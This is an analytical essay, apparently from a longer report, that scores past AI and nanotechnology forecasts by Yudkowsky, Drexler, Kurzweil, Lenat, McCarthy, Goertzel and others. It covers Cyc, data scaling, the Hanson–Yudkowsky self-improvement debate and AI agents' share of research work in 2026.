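In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, used the nanotechnology forecast as his first example of Yudkowsky's overconfidence. He quotes a text updated in 1999 in which Yudkowsky guesses that nanotechnology will arrive "no later than 2010", three years before the date Yudkowsky attributed to Drexler. Yudkowsky also recalls a graph projecting that the smallest objects people could manipulate would reach the size of atoms in about 2035. He dismissed the graph because of recent breakthroughs, but it would have been a better guide than his own judgement.

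Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time. Some readers still thought it unfair to count such early work, and one argued that breaking new ground inevitably produces a mixed record. In a follow-up, Garfinkel conceded that he had not adequately defended his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He stood by the nanotechnology example because very few young people predict extinction within a decade and then start an organisation to prevent it.

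In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that in 1997 or 1998 he heard people argue that defending against nanotechnology would be easy, and realised that nanotechnology could end human life. He concluded that he had to build AI first, "Just like I'd been originally planning to do". He regards this as a mistake because he had found a new reason for his old plan when he should have reconsidered it.

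The published argument depended on the deadline, since without it there was no reason to finish by 2010. But Yudkowsky had already wanted to build AI as fast as possible before he thought of the deadline, so disproving it in 1999 might not have changed what he did.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Critics had doubted assemblers from the start. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) describes gears with single atoms for teeth and pivots made from single chemical bonds, and refers to a "cult of Nanotechnology". The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections:

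- **Fat fingers:** A chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms. Controlling them all would take many tiny manipulators, which are made of atoms themselves and would not fit.
- **Sticky fingers:** Atoms would bond to the manipulator and refuse to let go.

Drexler answered in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between him and Smalley in December 2003. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms, and that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that a machine working in water could not make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry would replace that of enzymes if the machine worked without water. Drexler thought mechanical positioning would be enough, but Smalley did not believe that pushing molecules together could reliably produce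 the intended reaction.

Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to Drexler's actual design, but his question about chemistry was good. Drexler could point to single reactions, such as one in 2003, when a team in Osaka used only mechanical force to remove a silicon atom from a surface and put one back. Such examples do not establish how many kinds of reaction a machine could control, or how often it would make mistakes. A 2006 review by the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict either.

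The physicist Richard Jones raised a different problem in *Soft Machines* (2004). Rigid gears may be a poor design at the nanometer scale, because surfaces are sticky and heat constantly shakes everything. Cells use soft, flexible molecules that take advantage of the shaking.

### What the research produced

The US government has spent more than $40 billion on its National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001. Most of the money went to new materials, electronics and medicine, and very little to assemblers. In the 2007 edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler complained that molecular manufacturing had been a "taboo subject" in the United States for a decade, which he blamed on a misreading of his book. The lack of funding partly excuses the missed dates, but forecasters should have allowed for it.

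Zyvex, founded in 1997, tried to build an assembler. Yudkowsky's plan had recommended getting to know the company's staff to be ready for the breakthrough. By 2022 Zyvex's successor was selling a machine that draws lines less than a nanometre wide by removing hydrogen atoms from silicon. The machine is very precise, but it is slow and fills part of a room.

Three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making molecular machines. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester built one that travels along a molecular track and joins amino acids in a set order. It took hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds many every second.

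DNA has been easier to work with, because matching strands bind to each other. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape, and researchers have since made DNA arms, motors, and capsules that carry drugs in mice. In January 2025 a group at the University of Stuttgart reported DNA robots that change the shape of artificial cells and open channels in their membranes. These devices work in water and do one job each, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

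### Which forecasts survived

| Step | Forecaster | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can build a wide range of products molecule by molecule | Drexler | Not yet testable | Single reactions work, and he gave no firm date |
| Three-dimensional circuits take over from flat chips by 2019 | Kurzweil | Reached by another route | Specialised silicon chips supplied the computing power, with some stacked memory |
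| Technology shrinks about 5.6-fold a decade | Kurzweil | Held, roughly | The smallest robots shrank about fivefold |
| Robots in the brain's capillaries by 2029 | Kurzweil | Not yet testable | Three years remain, but the robots are far too large |
| Scans from inside the brain help supply the software for AI | Kurzweil | Reached by another route | Networks learned from human text |
| Nanotechnology arrives by about 2012 | Yudkowsky | Failed | No assembler exists |
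| Nanotechnology arrives before AI | Yudkowsky | Not yet testable | Neither has fully arrived, but AI is far ahead |

The failure of molecular nanotechnology to arrive did not affect Moravec's and Legg's forecasts, which required faster computers but did not specify how to make them. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for brain emulation could also work without nanotechnology, since researchers can slice and scan a preserved brain. Nor did the lack of nanotechnology undermine Kurzweil's date for AI, because he had named other ways to get both the hardware and the software. His forecasts of virtual reality inside the nervous system and expanded memory depend much more on nanorobots, and are now very unlikely to come true by 2029.

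Yudkowsky's AI forecast did not depend on nanotechnology either, because he had deliberately kept the two dates separate, but his case for urgency did depend on it. A mistaken deadline can do harm even if the AI forecast is sound, because people who believe the deadline will accept risks they would otherwise refuse. The satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes the March 1999 message, in which Yudkowsky wrote that the deadline was why he was "not being picky" about the kind of Singularity he would accept.

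### Making one technology wait for another

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 gives nanotechnology a 20% chance of arriving by 2029, and thinks AI has a 70% chance by then if it does. If AI is impossible without nanotechnology, its chance is

0.2 × 0.7 = 14%.

If AI also has a 40% chance without nanotechnology, the total is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46%.

If the forecaster then learns that nanotechnology will not arrive in time, the 14% falls to zero, but the 46% falls only to 40%. A forecaster should therefore say what would happen to AI if the other technology failed. The forecasts in the table that lasted had named an alternative or left the method open.

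Readers can wrongly find a future more convincing because it includes more inventions. *For FAI*, a post that questions why people bring nanotechnology into discussions of AI, points out that the two together are less likely than either alone. It describes AI as much more likely than nanotechnology, and compares building with molecules to making Lego models by shaking the box blindfolded. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might have both nanorobots and superintelligent AI in a century, but thought this less likely than many supposed.

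Specialists could be confident about the wrong technology. In a 2005 newsletter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), nanotechnology experts declined to say when, if ever, human-level AI would arrive, but they felt safe in predicting general-purpose molecular manufacturing.

### Nanotechnology built by AI

Defenders of nanotechnology can reply that it is merely late, and that AI will deliver it. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence would greatly speed up work on nanotechnology, including defences against it, and so should come first. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also expected an advanced AI to develop nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* argued more modestly that AI engineers would shorten the time between a laboratory result and a useful product.

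This could support Drexler's claim that assemblers are possible, and perhaps some of Kurzweil's forecasts of medical robots, but not the claim that nanotechnology would lead to human-level AI, because it puts the AI first.

Some evidence already supports the reply. Drexler's first step was to design new proteins, which was extremely difficult in 1986. AI programs now do this routinely, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on designing proteins and predicting their shapes. In 2025 David Baker's group reported using AI to design enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps. These proteins are still soft molecules that work in water, and someone has to make and test each design. Smalley's question about what chemistry would work without water remains open.

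## Forecasts that relied on hand-coded knowledge and designed minds

If neither brain scanners nor molecular machines supply the software for AI, people have to write it. Lenat, McCarthy and Goertzel all expected people to do so but disagreed about what was holding them up. Lenat thought programs lacked everyday knowledge, McCarthy thought researchers lacked ideas, and Goertzel thought the techniques mostly existed but nobody had seriously tried to combine them.

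### Lenat's plan for Cyc

Lenat's argument began with expert systems. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, he and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program performs well mainly because of what it knows about its subject. They presented the paper in 1987 and published a longer version in 1991. Their best example was Dendral, a 1960s program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one molecule, geometry alone left about 43 million possible structures. Chemical knowledge cut the number to about a million, and rules for interpreting one more kind of measurement left a single candidate.

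Expert systems failed badly outside their subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined entering a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots into a program for diagnosing skin diseases, which would then diagnose measles. A person would fall back on general knowledge, such as the fact that only living things get diseases. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought programs needed such knowledge too and could not learn much without it, because people learn new things by relating them to what they already know.

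They proposed a programme in three stages:

1. People enter a broad base of everyday knowledge by hand.
2. Once the program knows enough, it learns faster by reading.
3. When it has learned what people already know, it makes discoveries of its own.

The 1987 version estimated that the first stage would take under a million "frames" (entries that each describe one concept), about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. One of the three rough calculations supporting the figure of a million multiplied the 30,000 articles in an encyclopedia by 30 frames each. Another, from Minsky, assumed that people store four new memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which comes to about 800,000.

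They thought learning by reading might take another decade and produce a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. Since Cyc started in 1984, this puts the date at about 2004, though they also suggested that the whole programme might be possible before 2000. They called the evidence for the importance of knowledge overwhelming, but the evidence for the timetable only suggestive.

They were much less open to the alternatives. The paper includes "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of researchers' wishes, followed by the reply that the world is not like that.

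### How a rule base answers a question

Lenat and Feigenbaum gave a pair of sentences that a program should be able to understand: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Suppose that someone asks whether Wellington outlived Napoleon. Neither sentence answers the question, but a program could work it out from three rules:

- If an event saddens someone, that person has heard of it.
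- People hear of an event only after it happens.
- People are alive when they hear of something.

The program first has to guess that Napoleon's death was what saddened Wellington. It then infers that Wellington heard of the death, that he heard of it afterwards, and that he was alive at the time. The program answers yes and can show every step of its reasoning.

If the second sentence is changed to "Paris was saddened", the program can't interpret it, because its rules cover people. Someone has to add a rule that the name of a city can stand for its inhabitants. But with this rule, the program can also infer from "Paris is two thousand years old" that the inhabitants are that old. Someone then has to write an exception to the rule, and that exception will need exceptions too.

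Cyc once wrongly inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. It had a correct rule that bronze is still bronze after it melts, but nobody had thought to add a rule that a statue has to keep its shape.

Cyc's builders had ways to limit the damage from rules that did not always hold. Lenat (1995) explained in *CYC* that most rules were true only by default and within a stated context. For example, the rule that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts is wrong during heart surgery. The program therefore kept separate contexts for situations such as weddings, offices and camping trips, each with its own assumptions.

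Many questions involve two subjects that nobody has connected. In 1987, McCarthy asked Lenat and Feigenbaum how a program that knew about horses and about children's birthday parties would plan to bring a horse to a party. The program would have to consider the children's ages, whether they should take turns, and what to do about any who were afraid. A million entries make about half a trillion pairs, far too many to check by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum saw the number of possible combinations as an advantage, because a small knowledge base could yield a great many conclusions. However, it also gave the program far more inferences to search through.

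### Forty years of Cyc

By 1995, Cyc's builders had spent about 100 person-years and entered roughly a million rules covering 100,000 concepts. Lenat wrote that he had started the project "knowing we had little chance of success" because he saw no alternative. He had expected the program to begin learning by reading in the mid-1990s, and he thought it was now approaching that point.

Cyc's target date kept moving. In 2001 Lenat hoped that volunteers on the internet would bring Cyc to 100 million facts by 2007, which he by then thought was about as many as a typical person knows. The 1987 estimate had been a million frames, each of which could hold several facts. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers called it ready for commercial use, 31 years after the project began. One customer, the Cleveland Clinic, wanted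 doctors to find patients for clinical studies by typing questions in English. The builders had to add medical knowledge for this, as they would have for an ordinary expert system.

Liu's essay *Cyc*, described in the text as an obituary, puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over forty years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The project therefore used ten times the labour and four times the money of the 1987 plan without completing the plan's second stage. Cyc is hard to assess fully because the project was secretive. Outsiders could rarely test the system, and its builders published few results on standard tests. But a program that could learn freely by reading would have been extremely valuable, so its owners would have had a strong reason to demonstrate it.

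Lenat and Feigenbaum had also claimed that intelligent behaviour would need no sophisticated new methods of reasoning. But Cyc eventually had over 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, and its builders switched off the most general one in 2010 because it was too slow.

Lenat's diagnosis that AI lacked knowledge has held up much better than his remedy of coding that knowledge by hand. The success of language models suggests that he was right about the shortage, as Hanson was in 1998. In *Logic, Math and AI*, a retrospective on Lenat's work, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram agrees that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world. He calls Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need for more than logic.

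OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. At twenty tokens a sentence, that is 15 billion sentences, or 500 for every rule in Cyc. The comparison is crude because many of those sentences are repetitive or false, but it suggests how much everyday knowledge hand-coding would leave out.

In 2023, shortly before he died, Lenat wrote a paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposing to combine Cyc with language models. They hoped the models could help translate English into Cyc's formal language, because the models were often better than Cyc at understanding English. Cyc's hand-coded knowledge was originally supposed to make reading possible, but by 2023 language models could read without it.

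### McCarthy's missing ideas

McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", doubted that more facts or faster machines would be enough. Muehlhauser traced this view to a 1977 article in which McCarthy said AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs". McCarthy wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and thought it would take five to 500 years. A year later he gave the same range for domestic robots.

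McCarthy's range of five to 500 years runs from 1982 to 2477, so almost nothing could prove it wrong. Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn it into a prediction for about 2229. But someone who says "five to 500" is probably thinking in multiples, which puts the middle at the square root of 5 × 500, or 50 years, and the date at 2027. McCarthy deserves no credit for how good that date looks, because he never said that 50 years was the most likely wait. He was expressing his belief that nobody can schedule a breakthrough.

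In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers last revised in 2007, McCarthy wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough if only people knew how to program them. At 1 MIPS, the speed most AI researchers then had, a computer would need four days to produce one token with GPT-3 and about ten billion years to train it.

McCarthy could still turn out to be right about computing, since someone may yet find a method that needs far less of it. But he was wrong about what was holding the field back, since researchers knew about backpropagation by the 1980s and it worked far better once machines were faster. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec complained that McCarthy had passed on his attitude to generations of students. Moravec thought McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought, when most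 of the mind's work is unconscious. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a related objection to rules long before.

McCarthy was right that new ideas were necessary. The transformer and the method of training models to reason were two of them, but they were not the ideas he was looking for. He worked mainly on how to express common sense in logic, for example how a program could draw a conclusion and withdraw it when it received new information.

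### Goertzel's combined design

In a 2006 talk, *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity*, Goertzel argued that people could build AI beyond human level within ten years "if we really, really try". He was already developing his design at his company, Novamente, and in 2008 he released part of the work as the free software project OpenCog.

Goertzel's design had several modules that shared one store of knowledge. One reasoned about uncertain statements, another evolved small programs by trial and error, and a third selected which items to focus on. Each method is far too slow on its own when there are too many possibilities to try. Goertzel expected the modules to speed each other up, which he called cognitive synergy. For example, the reasoning module could reject unpromising programs before the evolving module tested them, and successful programs could suggest new statements to reason about.

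The ten years ended in 2016 without human-level AI. Goertzel can fairly reply that the effort he asked for never took place, since his projects had far smaller budgets than a leading AI laboratory. His previous company, Webmind, tried to build a thinking program in the late 1990s but ran out of money in 2001. By the rule for plans, his forecast has not failed, because nobody met its condition.

It is unclear what evidence should have persuaded a funder to back Goertzel's design. He argued that partial progress was hard to measure because the benefits of synergy might appear only when nearly all the modules were in place. If he was right, a disappointing early version would be weak evidence about the finished system, and funders would have had to pay for most of the project before learning whether the design was any good. By contrast, language models became easier to fund after 2020 because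 scaling laws let funders estimate results in advance.

### Learning the knowledge from text

Lenat had considered and rejected the statistical approach that eventually worked. In 1995 he gave the example of a typist who writes that Huck rested his bare toes on a warm wooden "sock". A person sees at once that the typist meant "dock". Lenat thought that statistics would lead a program to keep "sock", because the word often appears near "toes", and that the program needed common sense to correct the error.

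Six years later, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research published *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), which described an experiment on almost the same problem. They had programs choose between commonly confused words, such as "principal" and "principle", based on the surrounding words. No one had to label the training examples, because the correct answer was whatever the writer of an edited text had used. Other researchers had usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words from sources including news, literature and scientific abstracts, and tested the programs on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which was not among the sources.

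Banko and Brill compared four learning methods. All four kept improving up to a billion words of text, with each tenfold increase adding a similar amount of accuracy. The amount of text mattered more than the choice of method. Combining the methods by vote helped when there was little text, but not with the largest collections. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers should reconsider how they divided their spending between inventing algorithms and collecting text.

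Lenat could have accepted the result and kept his view, because choosing between two given words is much easier than understanding a page. His harder example was the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", in which "they" means the police. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions".

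That belief was reasonable in 1995, but it proved wrong. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a language model had correctly answered 90% of a standard set of 273 such questions. They suspected that some of the questions contained accidental clues, so they wrote a much larger and harder set called WinoGrande. The best models scored below 80% on it, while people scored 94%. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023.

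In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that, for text, simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They pointed out that machine translation and speech recognition had succeeded while seemingly easier language tasks had not. People translate documents and transcribe speech for their own purposes, so a program has plenty of examples to learn from. Google had already published counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages.

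Lenat and Feigenbaum had mocked the search for "the Maxwell's Equations of Thought", and Halevy and his colleagues at Google also thought that language was too messy for an elegant theory. The two groups disagreed over whether people should write down the messy details or let programs collect them. The Google researchers admitted that they did not know how to extract a complete model from so much text. Their examples mostly relied on counting words and phrases, and they did not foresee that very large neural networks would do this.

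The computer scientist Marcus Hutter connected text directly with general intelligence. In 2006 he offered a prize of €50,000 for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia into the smallest possible file. Compression depends on prediction. If a program gives the next symbol a probability p, it can store that symbol in

−log₂ p bits.

To compress an encyclopedia well, a program has to predict each symbol, because a symbol to which it assigned a 50% chance takes one bit to store, while one to which it assigned a 1 in 1,024 chance takes ten. Knowledge of grammar and of facts about the world improves these predictions. Legg, whose 2009 forecast has held up well, had been Hutter's doctoral student.

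The record fell steadily from 18.3 megabytes to 15.3 by 2017, or from 1.47 bits per character to 1.22, but the winning programs showed no general intelligence. This was partly because the rules excluded a huge network trained on other text. The size of the decompression program counted towards the total, which stopped people from hiding the text inside it, and the program had to run on an ordinary computer within a set time.

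Hutter chose a good measure of progress, but his prize excluded the most successful method, large language models. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind used the Chinchilla language model to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, the amount of text the prize has used since 2020. The model reduced it to 8.3% of its size, compared with about 11% for the best prize entry by 2024. But Chinchilla itself takes up about 140 gigabytes, and it had probably seen many of the articles in training.

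None of these researchers gave a date for human-level AI, and they are easy to pick out now that their approach has won. But anyone in 2009 could have found a case for learning from text in each of the experiment, the essay and the prize rules.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress eventually stalls, and a general method that uses more computing power overtakes their program. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat those built around human strategy. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

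Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" deserves some credit as a prediction, since it appeared a year before GPT-3. It is weaker as an explanation of earlier cases because Sutton chose the examples after knowing the results. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. For instance, people had designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn to recognize the same object separately in each part of an image.

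Cyc only partly fits the lesson. The hand-coded system lost to general learning methods, but those methods also depended on human knowledge, in the form of text. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. It is safer to conclude that hand-coding was a poor way to supply human knowledge than that AI could do without that knowledge.

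### Symbolic tools alongside learned models

AI systems still use symbolic methods extensively in 2026. A language model can make mistakes in long arithmetic, so developers let it write a short program and run it. Agents search databases and files by exact rules. Like Goertzel's design, these systems combine several components, but one learned network does most of the reasoning and determines when the others are used.

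The clearest success is in mathematics. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a neural network to suggest steps and Lean to check them, and learned from the proofs that passed. With a second program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In the computer-checked version of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, a learned model likewise found the argument and an exact program verified it.

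Lean also has a large base of hand-coded knowledge, a library called Mathlib that volunteers have written. It contains more than 200,000 theorems, and AI systems build on it. Lenat wanted something similar for common sense. Hand-coding works in mathematics because definitions are exact, a theorem has no exceptions, and the checker rejects a faulty proof immediately. Nobody has a comparable way to check a common-sense rule, such as one for when "Paris" means the people of Paris.

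### How the steps scored

| Step | Forecaster | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs lacked everyday knowledge | Lenat | Held | Language models became broadly useful after absorbing vast amounts of it |
| About a million hand-coded entries are enough to start learning by reading | Lenat | Failed | Cyc reached 30 million rules and still could not |
| Programs learn by reading from the mid-1990s | Lenat | Reached by another route | Neural networks did it over twenty years later, without hand-coded knowledge |
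| Intelligent behaviour needs no new methods of reasoning | Lenat | Failed | Cyc alone needed over 1,100 special modules |
| Statistics cannot work out what "they" refers to | Lenat | Failed | Language models usually get it right |
| AI needs new ideas | McCarthy | Held | The transformer was one |
| Slow computers were not holding AI back | McCarthy | Failed | Known methods improved enormously on faster machines |
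| Human-level AI five to 500 years after 1977 | McCarthy | Not yet testable | The range ends in 2477 |
| A designed combination of modules reaches human level in ten years | Goertzel | Not yet testable | Nobody made the effort he required |
| More text keeps improving simple learning methods | Banko and Brill | Held | The gains continued far beyond a billion words |
| Predicting text well requires knowledge of the world | Hutter | Held | Models that predict text better also answer more questions correctly |

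Someone who followed Lenat in 2005 would have correctly identified the shortage of knowledge, then spent years typing in rules. Following Banko and Brill would have led them to collect text, which was much more useful, but they might have kept counting phrases until others showed what a large neural network could do with it.

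## Forecasts that relied on AI improving itself

Lenat expected a program to start teaching itself once people had typed in enough facts. Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky expected a program to take over its own design. Good and Vinge thought people would first create a greater-than-human intelligence by other means, and that it would then design better machines. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement could begin well below human level and carry a program past it. An auditor can already score self-improvement as an explanation of how AI reaches human level, but most of its predicted later effects haven't had a chance to happen.

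### From Good's machine to seed AI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected this machine to start an intelligence explosion. The argument starts with the first such machine already built. Good thought its builders would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He theorized that meaning and memory depend on groups of neurons that become active together. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

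Vinge repeated Good's argument in 1993 but named four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, a very close link between person and computer, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, so Vinge could take his window of 2005 to 2030 from the hardware trend. Self-improvement explains only how fast things would move after greater-than-human intelligence arrived. He thought the runaway might take a month or two, or even a day or two, and that researchers might set it off unexpectedly while adjusting some parameters.

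Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so the machine would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. He was right about this if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is correct. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips does about a million times as many operations a second as Moravec estimated for the brain, and AI still falls short of the full range of human abilities.

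Yudkowsky's seed AI gave self-improvement a much larger job. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, traces the idea to a paper Yudkowsky published in 2007 and a blog post from 2008, in which an AI receives the task of redesigning its own methods of thinking. The model has four steps:

1. Programmers build a program with some general ability and access to its own design.
2. The program understands the design well enough to improve it.
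3. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find.
4. The gains continue past human level without waiting for people.

Yudkowsky thought a program would have advantages in improving itself that people lack. It could read its own code, and programmers could give it a built-in sense for code comparable to human vision.

Lenat had already tried something similar before Cyc with Eurisko, a program that used rules to find new rules, including rules for improving its rules. In 1981 it designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game *Traveller*. After a while its improvements stopped leading to further improvements. Lenat concluded that the program had too little knowledge and started Cyc, while Yudkowsky, who knew the case well, thought Eurisko's self-improvement was too weak to keep going.

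### When improvement feeds on itself

Whether self-improvement fades or explodes depends on two opposing effects. A more able AI does more research, but the easiest improvements go first and the remaining ones are harder to find. Let A be the AI's ability, and suppose that it does all the research:

dA/dt = k·Aᵖ / Aᵈ = k·Aʳ, where r = p − d.

Here k sets the initial pace, p measures how strongly ability raises research output, and d measures how quickly further improvements get harder. The table starts with A = 1 and uses k = 0.5 per year.

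| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | Growth continues, with ever longer doublings |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | Infinite ability after four years |

The last row means only that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that take a fixed time to run, because no real machine can become infinitely capable. The first doublings differ by only a few months, so someone who measured the start of the process with ordinary error could easily confuse a fading improvement with an explosive one.

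Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a process which feeds on itself should either peter out or "go FOOM", his word for an explosion, because only a very exact rate of diminishing returns would produce a smooth rise. The equation gives this partial support. Steady exponential growth does require r to be exactly 1 if the AI's ability is the only thing changing. But computing budgets also grow, for reasons outside the loop. If compute grows at a rate g and multiplies research output, then for any r below 1 ability settles into exponential growth at

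g / (1 − r).

Ability grows at the rate g when there is no feedback (r = 0) and at 2g when r is 0.5. Self-improvement can therefore double the pace of progress and then leave it steady. A wide range of values of r likewise give faster but steady growth.

The size of r has to be measured, and there is good evidence that d is above zero. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and Moore's law looked steady because the industry kept hiring more of them.

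### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI on a shared blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mostly disagree over whether one small project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using them on each other and to keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real example he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that a team build computer tools to help it build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.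 The team had predicted the future of computing better than almost anyone, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson thought the team failed to take off because useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a wide community of builders and users. He also listed conditions that help one competitor pull ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that hold it back, such as leaks and shared standards. He argued that information had come to leak much more easily since the first humans, so the winners of the farming and industrial transitions had dominated less than earlier winners.

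Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's tools helped engineers without changing their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would also get better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the human brain, which is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and gave humans control of the planet. Hanson attributed more of that success to culture, which let people accumulate and share what they learned.

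Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI's knowledge matters compared with its design. Hanson admired Cyc and agreed with Lenat that the lesson of Eurisko was that how much a system knows matters more than how cleverly it is designed. Yudkowsky expected a few deep ideas about intelligence to matter far more than the amount of knowledge.

| | Yudkowsky's model | Hanson's model | December 2026 |
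|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A small team with the right ideas needs little money | Progress takes large investments by many firms | Hanson was closer |
| Secrecy | One project can get far ahead before others notice | Leaks and copying keep rivals close | Hanson was closer |
| Generality | A few deep ideas produce a general mind | General ability needs many tools and a great deal of content | Each was partly right |
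| Speed | Weeks or even hours from about human level to far beyond it | Growth speeds up, but across much of the economy | Hanson was closer up to human level, and the rest is not yet testable |

Hanson forecast cost most accurately. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought he could build the program on a cluster of ordinary computers, but a single training run for a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

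Secrecy has not stopped rivals from copying each other quickly. DeepSeek published R1 and its training method four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. But Lambert wrote in March 2026 that two or perhaps three laboratories were turning into an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. If these laboratories keep more of their methods to themselves, Yudkowsky's model will fit the evidence better than it has so far.

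Generality is the hardest row to score. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules and games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could quickly overtake centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that success at it is little evidence of how many tools a general mind needs. Each was partly right about language models. One simple design, the transformer, learned a very wide range of skills, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but it learned them from a vast amount of human content, which fits Hanson's view. Neither had proposed that combination. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he defended in the debate had implied.

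### AI in AI laboratories

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Experiments per researcher had reached a record, though the company's compute had also grown. So many researchers were taking technical problems to agents that one support team stopped holding office hours. People still did most of the steering. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

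OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

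A success rate of 46% is impressive for one task, but an agent with that rate has only about a 2% chance of finishing a project that requires five such tasks in a row without help, if their outcomes are independent. This figure understates how useful agents are, because they can retry and people can correct them, but it does explain why people are still involved in the work.

A speed-up in part of the work also has a limited effect on the whole. If a fraction f of research time gets s times faster, the overall speed-up is

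1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

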